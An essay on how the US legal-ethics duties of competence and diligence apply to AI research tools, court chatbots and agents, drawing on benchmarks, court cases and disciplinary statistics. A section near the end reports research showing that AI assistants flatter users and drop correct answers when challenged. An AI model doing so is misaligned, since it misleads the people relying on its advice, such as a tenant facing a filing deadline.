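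A general practitioner's proficiency is often enough. The stakes also matter, so a major lawsuit ordinarily requires more preparation than a small one. The lawyer's experience is one of the listed factors, but inexperience doesn't lower the standard. The tenant needs an adequate defense whether the lawyer is new or experienced, and a new lawyer will have to work harder to provide it.

Competent handling of a matter also includes inquiry into the facts, which turns out to matter a great deal for chatbots.

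### Becoming competent

A lawyer can handle a problem competently without having seen one like it before. Under the comments, a newly admitted lawyer can be as competent as one with long experience, because all legal problems call for some of the same skills, such as analyzing precedent, evaluating evidence and drafting. Perhaps the most fundamental skill, according to the comments, is working out what kinds of legal problem a situation involves. A lawyer can enter a wholly unfamiliar field by studying it or by working with another lawyer who knows it. Lawyers can also accept a matter they are not yet competent to handle if reasonable preparation would make them competent.

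The client should not have to bear the full cost of that education. *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.1*, Ohio's version of the rule with its commentary, quotes an older standard that let a lawyer take on an unfamiliar matter only if the necessary study would not cause the client unreasonable delay or expense. Ohio also added a reminder that such a lawyer must be diligent and charge no more than a reasonable fee.

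In an emergency, a lawyer may help with a matter outside their skill if it is impractical to consult another lawyer or refer the matter to one, but only as far as the circumstances reasonably require. Suppose a tax lawyer's neighbor comes home on a Friday night and finds that her landlord has changed the locks. The tax lawyer can phone the landlord and demand that he let her back in, but should not handle the whole case. Ohio deleted the comment on emergencies, apparently because it thought the rule's own flexible wording was enough.

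These comments don't require a lawyer's competence to come from a particular source. A lawyer can gain it through study, experience or a knowledgeable colleague, so it would be hard to argue that competence gained another way, such as by training on a large amount of text, is the wrong kind. But the comments do assume that lawyers will notice when they lack competence, since they won't study to fill a gap they don't know about.

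### The technology comment

In 2009 the ABA set up its Commission on Ethics 20/20 to examine how technology was affecting the profession. In 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates adopted the commission's addition to the comments on Rule 1.1. Under what is now Comment 8, staying up to date as a lawyer includes knowing "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

Comment 8 names no particular technology. One member of the commission has suggested that the drafters deliberately kept it somewhat vague so that it could keep pace with lawyers' tools, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Being a Competent Lawyer in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. As a result, the comment doesn't specify how well a lawyer must understand any given tool.

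Comments guide the interpretation of a rule but do not add duties, and not every state has adopted this one. According to LawNext, 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted the duty of technology competence. Maryland's equivalent comment, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.1*, covers changes in the law and its practice but does not mention technology. The difference is probably small in practice, because a Maryland lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has still failed to be thorough.

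Lawyers still run into the familiar risks of AI tools, as CalMatters reported in August 2026 in *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a competent lawyer now needs a practical grasp of how the software fails. They warn particularly that it can produce a long run of sound analysis before inventing a case, by which time the reader has stopped checking. They derive this pattern from a mathematical model of a single component of a language model, which they call an intentional simplification. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how often commercial products behave this way, but the advice to keep checking is sound even without it.

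Comment 8 covers the benefits of technology as well as its risks, so a lawyer could in principle fall short by ignoring a useful tool. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules and guidance on legal AI, reports that in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility of a duty to use AI. A lawyer who spends ten hours on research that a tool does well in minutes may eventually have a problem with competence as well as billing.

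### Other lawyers, results and licences

Rule 1.1 requires what the matter reasonably needs, whereas the malpractice standard of care requires what lawyers normally do in similar circumstances. The two tests usually lead to the same result. They could differ in a county where landlords must register their rental units but none of the eviction lawyers ever checks whether they have. A tenant's lawyer who also didn't check might defeat a negligence claim by showing that other lawyers do the same, but would still have skipped something the case needed. D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.1* includes both tests, adding in a second paragraph that lawyers must serve clients with the skill and care that other lawyers generally give in similar matters.

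Professional discipline and malpractice also differ when a mistake does no harm. Suppose a lawyer cites an invented case, the other side catches it, the judge accepts a corrected brief, and the client wins anyway. A disciplinary authority could still treat the lawyer's work as incompetent, but the client would have no malpractice claim worth bringing because the mistake caused no loss.

Competence doesn't guarantee a good result. A tenant who owes six months' rent and has no defense will probably lose, even if the lawyer reads every document, files on time and argues well. A lawyer who never opens the file might still win because the landlord fails to turn up. Judging an AI tool by how many of its users win would therefore be a mistake, at least without knowing how strong their cases were.

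A licence differs from competence because it records that a lawyer met the state's requirements for admission, perhaps decades ago, while Rule 1.1 applies to each matter separately. A tax lawyer with thirty years' experience who takes an eviction case without studying eviction law is licensed but not competent to handle it. A courthouse clerk may know eviction procedure better than most lawyers and still have no licence to practice law. An AI tool that passed a bar exam would have shown some legal knowledge but, like the clerk, would have no licence.

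### What a reviewer can inspect

Whether software could satisfy Rule 1.1's definition of competence depends on whether the four elements describe work or a state of mind. Each element leaves evidence that an outsider can examine.

| Element | What a reviewer could examine in a lawyer's work | What software would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the advice states current local law correctly | Correct answers to many questions, with sources that support them |
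| Skill | Whether the draft applies that law well to the client's facts | Good analysis and drafting on unfamiliar facts |
| Thoroughness | What the lawyer checked, and what a second lawyer finds missing | Few omissions when an expert redoes the work |
| Preparation | Notes, research records and documents gathered before the deadline | Records of the facts it asked for and the sources it retrieved |

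A lawyer who looks up the eviction deadline in the statute knows as much about it as Rule 1.1 requires. A disciplinary authority would judge that knowledge by the advice the lawyer gave, even though knowledge sounds more like a state of mind than the rule's other requirements do.

A lawyer who guesses that the deadline is five days, and happens to be right, gives the tenant correct advice but does not do competent work. Competent work required checking the deadline, and a check usually leaves a record. It did not require the lawyer to feel certain or to care about the tenant. Similarly, one language model might produce the right deadline from its training alone while another retrieves the current statute first, and a reviewer with access to their records could tell which one had checked.

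Disciplinary authorities judge a lawyer's understanding by the lawyer's work, and a lawyer who understood the tenant's position perfectly but drafted nothing useful would still fail the client. A skeptic could object that a system which predicts the next word doesn't understand law, and so can't have knowledge or skill whatever it writes. The skeptic may be right about understanding, but the objection is more useful as a prediction that a system without it will fail on unusual facts, because testers can check that.

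Software could therefore meet all four elements if they are read as descriptions of work. But like the electronic calendar, it would not be bound by the standard.

### The Stanford study

By early 2024, some vendors were making bold promises about their legal research tools. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested such promises. The researchers, mostly from Stanford, wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered them in advance so that they couldn't adjust the test to suit the results. They put the queries to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or a false claim that a source supported it.

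The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered 42% accurately. The other Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

Some of the errors were subtler than an invented case. The Westlaw tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. In a trial query before the main study, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law test that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Such errors happen partly because most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, and a passage can do that but still come from the wrong state or predate the decision that overruled it.

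These numbers are for products from the first half of 2024, so they don't show how often legal AI makes mistakes now. People still cite them, and Williams does so in the present tense in 2026.

### AI against lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published two comparisons of AI tools with human lawyers in 2025. The February report covered products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as extracting information from documents and summarizing them, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers did better on two tasks, redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and research in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. Overall, the AI tools beat the lawyers in easy cases but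 fell short in complex ones.

The October report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), is the best available comparison of AI tools with lawyers on legal research. Law firms contributed 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer them, using any resource except generative AI. Three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the same questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without being told where it came from. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and suitability for sending to a colleague or client 10%.

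The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi, whose own product scored 80%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialized products, but the specialized products scored an average of six points higher for their sources.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, and Vals AI says they had an edge on questions that called for context, judgment or a complex review of several jurisdictions. They also received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI suspects that they lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer, though some clients would prefer a shorter answer. Every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction's law.

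Some of Vals AI's published figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and trailed by an average of 9 on the questions they lost. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was between 5 and 9, so the overall averages are safer to rely on.

The choice of products probably makes AI look better than it is. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in the first study chose not to appear in the second. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

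The lawyers' 69% score gives some reason to doubt that a lawyer's answer is the safe one, though it doesn't mean they were incompetent on a third of the questions, because evaluators also took off points for weak sources and presentation. Outscoring lawyers is good evidence that a tool's research meets the standard of other lawyers. It is weaker evidence of competence under Rule 1.1, because both the tool and the lawyers may have fallen short of what a particular matter needed.

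Vals AI tested software working alone, but many lawyers now work with such software. In a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model; or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with significant gains ranging from about 34% to 140%. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students without AI, who also had some. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tools caused the improvement, though experienced lawyers might gain less than students.

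### Evidence from 2026

Vendors have since released much stronger models than any of these, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current tools can do with similar questions, but the 2026 research that Williams reviews includes no newer comparison on the same scale as the October one. In one of the studies, Salinas and colleagues had law professors compare AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors. The professors generally preferred the AI's answers, but they were judging which would be better for students, and the researchers did not score the answers against a known standard of correctness.

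Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and tested how well AI systems could find them. The most sensitive system caught 83% of the errors, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems were reliable at finding cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but unreliable at finding wrong page references and citations that misrepresented a source. If this pattern holds, AI checking will remove the obvious errors first and leave those a busy lawyer is also most likely to miss. Hallucination rates did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next.

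### The Los Angeles court's chatbots

The Los Angeles County Superior Court has tried using AI to help people who mostly have no lawyer. A family-law chatbot there was only 60% accurate, too unreliable to deploy, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a guide for regulators of consumer-facing tools.

The chatbot had no access to the facts of the user's case, and family-law questions seldom have a useful general answer. A parent's right to move to another state with a child can depend on whether a court has already made a custody order, what the order says and whether the other parent agrees. The deadline for a response can depend on when and how the other side delivered the papers. Without those facts, a user can end up with the wrong deadline even if the chatbot states the rule correctly.

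The court had more success with a tool for traffic tickets. Its use more than tripled after a redesign gave it access to the user's citation, so that it could offer options for that ticket instead of general ones. Bednarz and colleagues conclude that tools need to gather facts early and in a structured way. The comparison only loosely supports this, since it sets the accuracy of one tool against the popularity of another, and traffic tickets are simpler than custody disputes. Bednarz and colleagues also don't explain how anyone arrived at the 60% figure. But their conclusion fits the comments to Rule 1.1, under which competent handling of a matter includes inquiring into the facts. A chatbot that has information about family law but none about the family lacks preparation more than knowledge. Two remedies are connecting it to the court's records and having it question the user.

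The court launched a chatbot called CourtHelp on its new website in July 2025, and it has since won a 2026 technology award, according to California Courts. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, said in the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Supports Access to Justice in Los Angeles Courts* that the chatbot draws only on the websites of the court and California's Judicial Council. Someone who asks how to respond to an eviction case gets step-by-step instructions and links to the forms. This is easier than advising on a custody dispute because the steps are largely the same for everyone.

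CourtHelp carries a warning that its answers might be wrong. Slayton said the clerk in the self-help center probably isn't always right either, and gives no such warning. He gave no error rate for either, and an award doesn't measure accuracy. But his comparison is the relevant one for tenants who use the court, who mostly don't have a lawyer. He said only 14% of defendants in the court's eviction cases had one over the previous year, compared with about 94% of landlords.

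### What the tests leave out

Under the comments to Rule 1.1, perhaps the most fundamental legal skill is working out what kind of problem a person has. Participants in the October Vals study had little chance to show this skill, because a lawyer had already identified the legal issue, each prompt indicated which jurisdiction's law to search, and nobody answered follow-up questions.

Joan Togstad asked whether she had a case. If a tester turned her story into an exam question, a tool could score well by giving a sound opinion on medical negligence without mentioning the two-year limit, unless the reference answer included it. People without lawyers are especially likely to ask the wrong question, and Bednarz and colleagues note that many don't recognize that their problem is a legal one.

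Vals AI got a little evidence on this point by accident. One of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction, and three of the four AI products, like the lawyers, noticed the mistake and answered under the correct law. The company discarded the question because the error was unintended. A single question proves little, but the result suggests that these tools can sometimes notice a problem nobody has pointed out. Testers could measure how often by including such errors deliberately.

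Omissions are also hard to catch afterward. A reader can look up a false citation, but Williams points out that nothing in a document reveals that the controlling case or a crucial fact is missing. The only way to find such a gap is to redo the work. He also criticizes existing studies for counting how often tools fail without grading how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. A tenant who knows that a tool is 80% accurate still doesn't know whether the other 20% are minor slips or wrong deadlines.

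Gathering facts is a conversational skill, so single questions can't test it. The tenant may not mention that the landlord refused her last rent check, because she doesn't know it matters, but a lawyer would ask. A better test would use a simulated client who knows such facts and reveals them only when asked the right question. The test could also check whether the tool confirms the details of what the person has done. Stanford researchers asked people why they lined up outside the Los Angeles self-help centers instead of going online. As Slayton recalled, people said they were terrified of making a mistake and wanted someone to confirm that they had the right form.

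A competent lawyer also knows when to send a client to someone else. Slayton wants AI to handle what it can and then direct people to the self-help center's staff. California Courts' *Using AI for Your Court Case?* gives litigants the general advice to talk to a lawyer for legal help. A chatbot can attach that advice to every answer, but a tenant with five days left before a deadline would see the same words as someone asking about the court's opening hours, and would learn nothing about how urgent her problem is. A test of how well a tool refers people would have to count needless referrals as well as missed ones, and check whether the tool sent the tenant to someone who could see her before the deadline.

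## Diligence under Rule 1.3, and whether a tool can show it

Knowing the right deadline helps the tenant only if somebody files her answer on time. Model Rule 1.3 is a single sentence requiring a lawyer to "act with reasonable diligence and promptness in representing a client". Most of the detail is in five comments, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.3 Diligence* prints in full.

### The five comments

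Under the first comment, a lawyer should pursue a client's matter despite opposition, obstruction or personal inconvenience, and should act with commitment, dedication and zeal. If the landlord's lawyer ignores three requests for the repair records, the tenant's lawyer has to try something else. But a lawyer need not press for every possible advantage, has some discretion over tactics, and can treat the other side with courtesy.

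The second comment requires lawyers to control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently. A lawyer with far too many files therefore falls short of this requirement even before missing a deadline.

The third comment to Rule 1.3 begins: "Perhaps no professional shortcoming is more widely resented than procrastination." Delay can destroy a client's legal position, as it did when Joan Togstad's time limit for suing passed. Even when delay doesn't harm the client's case, it can cause needless anxiety and make the client trust the lawyer less. A lawyer may still agree to a reasonable postponement that won't hurt the client.

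Under the fourth comment, a lawyer should carry a matter through to its conclusion unless the relationship properly ends first. Long-standing clients may assume a lawyer is still looking after their affairs, so the lawyer should clear up any doubt, preferably in writing. A lawyer who loses the tenant's eviction trial must discuss a possible appeal with her before leaving the case, even if they had not agreed who would handle one.

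Under the fifth comment, diligence may require a lawyer who practices alone to have a plan for death or disability that names another competent lawyer to review the files, notify the clients and decide whether anything needs urgent attention. Few sole practitioners seem to have one. In Illinois, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) asks lawyers about their plans every year. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), only 2,786 of 12,070 sole practitioners, about 23%, had a written plan, although 58% were over 60.

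Some jurisdictions have changed the text of the rule. Under California's version, as quoted by the Bar Association of San Francisco, lawyers breach the rule only if they intentionally, repeatedly, recklessly or with gross negligence fail to be diligent. Missing one deadline through ordinary carelessness would not breach it, though the client could still sue. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.3* requires zeal in its text and separately forbids lawyers to intentionally harm a client or intentionally fail to seek the client's lawful objectives.

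### Diligence, competence and communication

A lawyer can be competent without being diligent, and the reverse. Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to keep clients informed, adds a third way to fail. The tenant with five days to respond could meet any of these lawyers:

| What the lawyer does | What went right | Rule breached |
|---|---|---|
| An eviction expert drafts a flawless answer and files it on the sixth day | The legal work | 1.3, diligence |
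| A lawyer files on the second day but misreads the statute and omits the best defense | The timing | 1.1, competence |
| A lawyer files a good answer on time but never mentions the landlord's settlement offer | The legal work and the timing | 1.4, communication |
| A lawyer phones every day to admit having done nothing, and the deadline passes | The updates | 1.3, diligence |

Rules 1.1 and 1.3 overlap when a lawyer misses a deadline because of a legal mistake. Restrepo and colleagues imagine a law firm's chatbot that gives a client the wrong time limit, causing the client to miss the deadline. They classify this as the firm's failure of competence and supervision. They also read Rule 1.3 as requiring a lawyer to check every citation, quotation and holding that an AI tool supplies, although this could just as easily count as thoroughness under Rule 1.1. Which rule applies seldom matters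 to a lawyer, who can face charges under both. It matters more for testing software, because a set of legal questions measures competence but almost nothing about diligence.

### How common neglect is

Neglect remained the most common grievance in Illinois in 2025. The state opened 5,586 investigations that year, and the ARDC counted 1,335 allegations of neglect, compared with 768 of incompetence and 736 of poor communication. One investigation can involve several allegations. According to the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct, neglect was also the most common grievance in Ohio that year, at 20%. Judicial misconduct was second, at 8%.

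Most of these are only allegations. Illinois closed more than half of the investigations it concluded in 2025 after an initial review. Clients can also recognize neglect, such as an unreturned call, more easily than bad legal work, such as a brief that omits the best argument. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how much more common neglect is than incompetence.

Neglect is less prominent in the cases authorities prosecute. The ARDC's *2025 Annual Report Highlights* (2025) reports that 65% of prosecutions involved dishonesty. Fucile's *Hard at Work* (2024) reports that 9% of disciplinary cases in Washington State's 2023 report included a breach of Rule 1.3, though Fucile still thinks this share is disproportionately high for a one-line rule.

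### Holland v. Florida

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. Florida* (2010) describes how Albert Holland's lawyer neglected him for years while he was on death row. A Florida jury had convicted Holland of murdering a police officer. Federal law gave him one year from October 1, 2001 to file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal court to review whether a prisoner's detention is lawful. Time spent challenging his conviction in the state courts would not count toward that year.

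Florida appointed Bradley Collins to represent him 37 days into that year. Collins took another 316 days to file the state challenge, leaving 12 days of the federal filing period.

While the state case was pending, Holland wrote to ask Collins to preserve his claims for federal court, and Collins assured him that he would. But between April 2003 and January 2006 Collins communicated with him only three times, always by letter. Holland twice asked the Florida Supreme Court to remove Collins. The state objected that a prisoner with a lawyer could not file his own papers, and the court agreed. The Florida Bar also rejected a complaint from him. In March 2005 Holland wrote to ask Collins to file the federal petition before the deadline, and in June he wrote again about filing it. Collins did not reply to either letter.

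The Florida Supreme Court ruled against Holland that November, and the federal clock restarted on December 1. Collins did not tell him, and the remaining 12 days ran out. Holland learned of the ruling in the prison library on January 18, 2006. He wrote his own petition immediately and mailed it the next day, about five weeks late. Collins then told him that the time limit had expired before Collins was appointed. This was wrong, and Holland wrote back with the correct starting date.

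The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a federal court could use equitable tolling to excuse the late petition, not whether to discipline Collins. Equitable tolling lets judges extend some deadlines in the interests of fairness, but only if the person asking has pursued their rights diligently and something extraordinary prevented them from filing on time. The federal appeals court had held that a lawyer's negligence, even gross negligence, could never justify tolling without something like bad faith, dishonesty, divided loyalty or mental impairment.

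The Supreme Court rejected that test as too rigid. A lawyer's simple miscalculation of a deadline would not justify an extension, but Collins had ignored repeated letters, failed to research the deadline and kept his client uninformed for years. The Court thought this might well be extraordinary, and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether to grant the extension. It found that Holland had been diligent enough, because the doctrine requires reasonable diligence rather than the greatest possible diligence.

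Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wanted a clearer test. A lawyer is the client's agent, so the law usually treats the lawyer's mistakes as the client's own. Alito thought this held even for gross negligence, but not when a lawyer had abandoned the client and stopped acting as an agent in any meaningful sense. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the silence before November 2005 and the mistaken letters after the deadline were irrelevant because neither had prevented a timely filing. He considered the only remaining lapse, between them, ordinary negligence.

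Scalia's approach seems to me too narrow an account of neglect, whatever its merits as a reading of the statute. Years of unanswered letters are a different kind of failure from a single unanswered letter, which may be an oversight. A lawyer shows diligence over the life of a case, so it is hard to judge from a few weeks of it.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the idea of abandonment in *Maples v. Thomas* (2012). Cory Maples, on death row in Alabama, had two volunteer lawyers at a large New York firm. Both left the firm in 2002 without telling him or the court. When the Alabama court ruled against him the next year, the firm's mailroom returned the lawyers' copies of the ruling unopened. A local lawyer received a copy but assumed the New York lawyers would deal with it. The 42-day deadline to appeal passed, and the Supreme Court held that the abandonment was a good enough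 reason to excuse missing it.

Relief of this kind lets a case proceed but doesn't guarantee a win. A federal district court later ruled for Holland, finding that Florida had violated his right to represent himself. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Holland v. Florida* (2014) and ordered the lower court to reinstate his conviction and death sentence.

A self-represented litigant who missed a deadline because of a chatbot would probably struggle to use either case. A court that saw the chatbot as a tool would treat its mistake as the litigant's own. The litigant also couldn't easily argue abandonment, which requires an agent who was acting for the client and then stopped.

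### Chatbots without an open file

An ordinary chatbot does nothing between messages. If the tenant asks on Monday how to respond to the eviction suit, she may get good advice within seconds. On Friday, when her answer is due in court, the chatbot does nothing unless she types again. It has no file for her case, no calendar with her hearing date, and no duty to find out whether she filed.

Some products now keep notes from one chat to the next or send reminders at set times. A reminder helps with a date the tenant already knows. It won't help if the judge moves the hearing to an earlier date and she misses the notice, because a chatbot with no connection to the court's records can't detect the change.

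It may not be fair to criticize a chatbot for failing to follow up. A lawyer can agree to answer a single question, and the duty of diligence then mostly ends with the answer. But under the fourth comment to Rule 1.3, the lawyer must make sure the client knows this. A chatbot could meet the same standard by plainly telling the user at the end of its reply that nobody will check on her case, that her answer to the complaint is due on Friday, and that she must file it herself.

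### Agents that follow a case

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. Suppose one has access to the tenant's email and to the court's docket, the official record of what has happened in her case. To handle a deadline, it would have to:

1. notice a new order and recognize that it requires a response;
2. work out when the response is due, allowing for weekends, holidays and local rules;
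3. gather the missing facts from the tenant and draft the response;
4. get her approval and file it;
5. confirm that the court accepted the filing, and fix it if the clerk rejected it;
6. tell her what happened and keep watching the docket.

An agent that did all this reliably would be doing what Rule 1.3 requires of a lawyer. It would also have helped Holland, because a program checking the Florida Supreme Court's docket every morning would have found the November ruling the day after it appeared, two months before he did. But counting the 12 days also required legal knowledge. Collins seems to have thought that asking the U.S. Supreme Court to review the state ruling would keep those days from running, which it didn't. An agent that made the same mistake would have checked the docket every day and still missed the deadline.

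Small error rates add up over a long case. If a case has 60 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of completing them all without an error. A second check that catches nine out of ten errors raises this to about 94%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them later, which is too pessimistic for some steps and too optimistic for others. Errors add up the same way in law offices, which is one reason they keep two calendars.

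Direct evidence on agents that run a court case for months is scarce, so the best guide is research on other long tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, and the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Neglected legal cases go wrong in similar ways. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model reaching the limit on how much text it could consider, so raising that limit might not have prevented them.

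In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the research organization METR ranked tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, that length was about an hour. At an 80% success rate, it was only about 15 minutes.

Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so neither result is a good estimate of what current agents can do. The gap between METR's two figures still matters, because an agent that usually finishes a day's work may be dependable only on much shorter jobs. Even 80% reliability would be far too low for a law firm's filing deadlines.

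A proper test of legal diligence could run an agent through a simulated year of one case, with long quiet stretches, a rescheduled hearing, a filing that the clerk rejects and a client who stops answering. Testers would count both missed deadlines and unnecessary filings, since an agent could meet every deadline by responding to everything.

### When the service stops

The tenant's subscription may lapse before her case ends, perhaps because she has lost her job, which may also be why she is behind on the rent. If the agent then stops working, court notices may go to an account that nobody reads. Maples was in much the same position when the envelopes went back to Alabama, except that his lawyers were responsible for telling him they had left.

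A lawyer whose client stops paying can often withdraw, but still has to protect the client when withdrawing. A service designed to the same standard would warn the tenant before stopping, list every pending deadline, let her download the file and keep forwarding court notices for a while, none of which is technically difficult.

Legal AI companies also close. ROSS Intelligence, which sold an AI research tool to lawyers, announced in December 2020 that it would shut down the following month because it could not afford to keep fighting a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters. Its customers were mostly lawyers, who could do their research elsewhere. But if a tenant relied on an AI tool that closed halfway through a case, there might be nobody to take over. The fifth comment is meant to prevent the same problem when a sole practitioner dies. The system is imperfect for human lawyers too. When nobody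 suitable is available, the ARDC can ask to take charge of a lawyer's files itself, as it did in two matters in 2025.

A company can also withdraw a model while the service continues. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o to paying users within days after many of them complained. A replacement may be better at legal work overall but handle a particular task differently. If the agent's notes on the tenant's case are complete, a new model can use them to take over the case, as a new lawyer would. But if the landlord's lawyer agreed to an extension and only an earlier chat mentions it, the new model may not have that information.

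### Telling the client what she wants to hear

Rule 1.3 requires commitment to the client's interests, which sometimes means telling the client things they don't want to hear. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. For instance, an assistant would often abandon a correct answer when the user asked whether it was sure. Training partly explains this. Developers use people's ratings to teach a model which answers are good, and people tend to prefer answers that match their views, sometimes even over correct ones.

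The problem has also affected widely used products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Developers have since worked on the problem, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how often current models do this, but training still encourages it as long as it rewards answers that users like.

There is also a commercial incentive, according to Erickson (2026) in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. Companies design chatbots to keep people talking, and telling users they are mistaken may make them less satisfied in the short run. Erickson would hold chatbots, or the companies behind them, to a fiduciary standard that puts the user's best interests before engagement. The essay offers no measurements of its own, but it helps explain what loyalty means. A loyal adviser doesn't profit at the client's expense, and sometimes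 challenges the client's impulses.

Agreement could be disastrous for the tenant. Suppose she writes that her landlord never fixed the heating, so surely he can't evict her and she can ignore the court papers. A sycophantic answer would confirm that the broken heating gives her a strong defense, which may be true, but not mention the papers. A diligent lawyer would tell her that she will probably lose by default unless she responds by Friday.

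Sycophancy can also look like zeal. The tenant may want to accuse the landlord of fraud, seek penalties against his lawyer and oppose the landlord's request for another week. Under the first comment, a lawyer doesn't have to do all of this, and a sensible one might agree to the extra week in exchange for more time for the tenant to move out. Software that drafts whatever she asks for would seem more committed to her than the lawyer, but the extra filings would try the judge's patience and take up the tenant's limited time.

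Disagreeing with clients isn't a reliable sign of loyalty either. Holland was right about the federal deadline and Collins was wrong, so a lawyer who had done what Holland said would have served him better. It is more useful to test whether a tool's agreement depends on the user being right. Testers could write a set of legal claims, half of them true, present each one in both a confident and a doubtful tone, and see whether the tool's answers depend on the law or on the user's tone.

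### Software that doesn't get tired

Supporters of AI tools can point out that much human neglect has causes that don't apply to software, such as drinking, burnout or dislike of a client. The ARDC identified an impairment, such as addiction or a mental health problem, in 38% of the lawyers whom Illinois sanctioned in 2025. Sole practitioners made up 60% of those sanctioned but only 24% of lawyers in private practice. This is consistent with people working alone being more likely to fall behind, although there could be other explanations. A computer can also easily check ten thousand dockets every morning, which a person would find tedious.

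This is a strong argument for using software to watch deadlines, but a weaker one for leaving a whole case to an agent. A program doesn't tire, but it can still lose track of its work, as the vending machine experiments found, and a new chat can begin without the old one's contents. Heavy demand can also slow a service down or take it offline, perhaps on the afternoon when the tenant's answer is due.

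Software failures can also be much larger. A lawyer who stops opening the mail harms the clients of one office, usually over months in which somebody might notice. If an update makes an agent count a court holiday as a working day, the agent could immediately give the wrong deadline in every case it is handling in that state.

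## What a lawyer who uses AI still owes the client

If an AI agent miscounts a court holiday in the tenant's case, the lawyer is responsible for the missed deadline. The tenant hired the lawyer, and Rules 1.1 and 1.3 bind the lawyer no matter who or what counted the days. Lawyers have long delegated work to clerks, paralegals and junior colleagues while keeping their duties to the client. Restrepo and colleagues call competence and diligence non-delegable. If these duties could be delegated, a lawyer could shed them by buying software. The lawyer may have a contract claim against the vendor, but that does not reduce what the lawyer owes the tenant.

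### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The committee explained what the existing rules require of a lawyer who uses such a tool. The opinion is advisory, so states can depart from it, but Williams treats it as the national baseline.

Under Rule 1.1, the lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of the particular tool's "capabilities and limitations". Lawyers don't have to become AI experts, and they can draw on other people's expertise, but they have to keep up as the tools change. For example, the tenant's lawyer would want to know whether the tool looks up the current eviction statute or answers from its training alone.

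According to the committee, how much checking the lawyer must do depends on the generative AI tool and the task. Brainstorming needs less checking than a brief, and a legal product that has served the lawyer well may need less than a general chatbot. In the committee's example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts can read some of the contracts, compare them with the tool's summaries and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest.

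The lawyer can estimate the risk that remains after sampling of this kind. If 100 randomly chosen summaries contain no errors, the lawyer can be about 95% confident that the tool gets fewer than 3% wrong, because a tool with a 3% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). In a set of 2,000 contracts, there could still be nearly 60 bad summaries. A lawyer might accept this in a first survey of a company's leases, but not if one missed clause could stop a merger.

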